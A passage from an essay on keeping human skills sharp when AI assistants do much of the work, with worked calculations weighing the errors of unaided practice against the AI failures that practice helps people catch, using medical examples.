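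These proposals are sensible, but they rest on argument and experience rather than trials of the rules, and none establishes how many unaided cases are enough. A minimum of 200 cases is easy to audit, but one trainee may be competent after 100 and another still not after 300. It would be better to give trainees access to the AI when they pass an unaided test, with a minimum number of cases to ensure they have seen some variety.

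Unaided work can also reinforce a mistake. Tsim and colleagues argue that a trainee who has picked up a flawed skill from AI needs a human expert to examine his reasoning. If he practises alone, the flaw may go unnoticed.

The AI-free session is probably the simplest of these rules to test. A group of hospitals could randomly assign departments to hold one every week, every month or never, and compare how their doctors perform on the same recorded cases a year later. The results would also show how quickly skills fade without practice, which is needed to set the practice schedule.

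### When practice costs too much

Practice takes time, and when people practise on real work, somebody else bears the risk. A doctor who switches off the AI to stay in practice may miss an adenoma that the AI would have caught. The benefit goes mostly to later patients, who will need the doctor's skill when the AI fails.

The earlier calculation can weigh the errors made during unaided practice against the errors that practice prevents. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 task in 1,000 and the person rescues 90% of its failures, which leaves 1 harmful error per 10,000 tasks. Suppose the person then does 5% of the tasks alone, making 3 harmful errors per 10,000 of them, and this practice raises the rescue rate to 95%. Per 10,000 tasks overall, the unaided tasks add 0.15 harmful errors and the assisted ones 0.475, for a total of about 0.63, which is more than a third lower than without practice.

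With a much better assistant, the same practice does harm. If the assistant fails on 1 task in 50,000 and nobody rescues its failures, there are 0.2 harmful errors per 10,000 tasks. If the person does 5% of the tasks alone and learns to rescue half the failures, the total rises to about 0.25. The person would have to rescue about 74% of the failures to break even. This calculation leaves out outages, which could still justify some practice.

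Organisations can often keep people in practice without putting anyone at risk. Practising on a simulator takes only time and money. In work without time pressure, such as reading scans, the doctor can decide first and then look at the AI's answer, so the patient still gets the AI's help. Practising only on low-risk patients is also safer, but those are mostly easy cases, and the assistant may fail on the hard ones.

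Keeping staff in practice can reduce output considerably. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker lets its staff's practice lapse, and they detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half at all times raises the organisation's costs by about 15%. Staff could detect 50.6% without any extra practice if they were allowed to wrongly flag 20% of sound work during the interruption instead of 5%. A software team might accept four times as many false alarms for a week, but an emergency department might not be able to deal with them.

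Practice is not worth paying for when even a skilled person could not act in time. If serious harm follows within a second or two of a failure, the money should go into an automatic response. Practice is also hard to justify when the assistant fails no more often than a practised person, can reach a safe stop, and leaves any remaining work to someone else. If the only worry is an outage, a hospital with 30 radiologists could train six of them well instead of keeping all 30 in practice, keep at least one of the six on duty at all times, and postpone whatever can wait.
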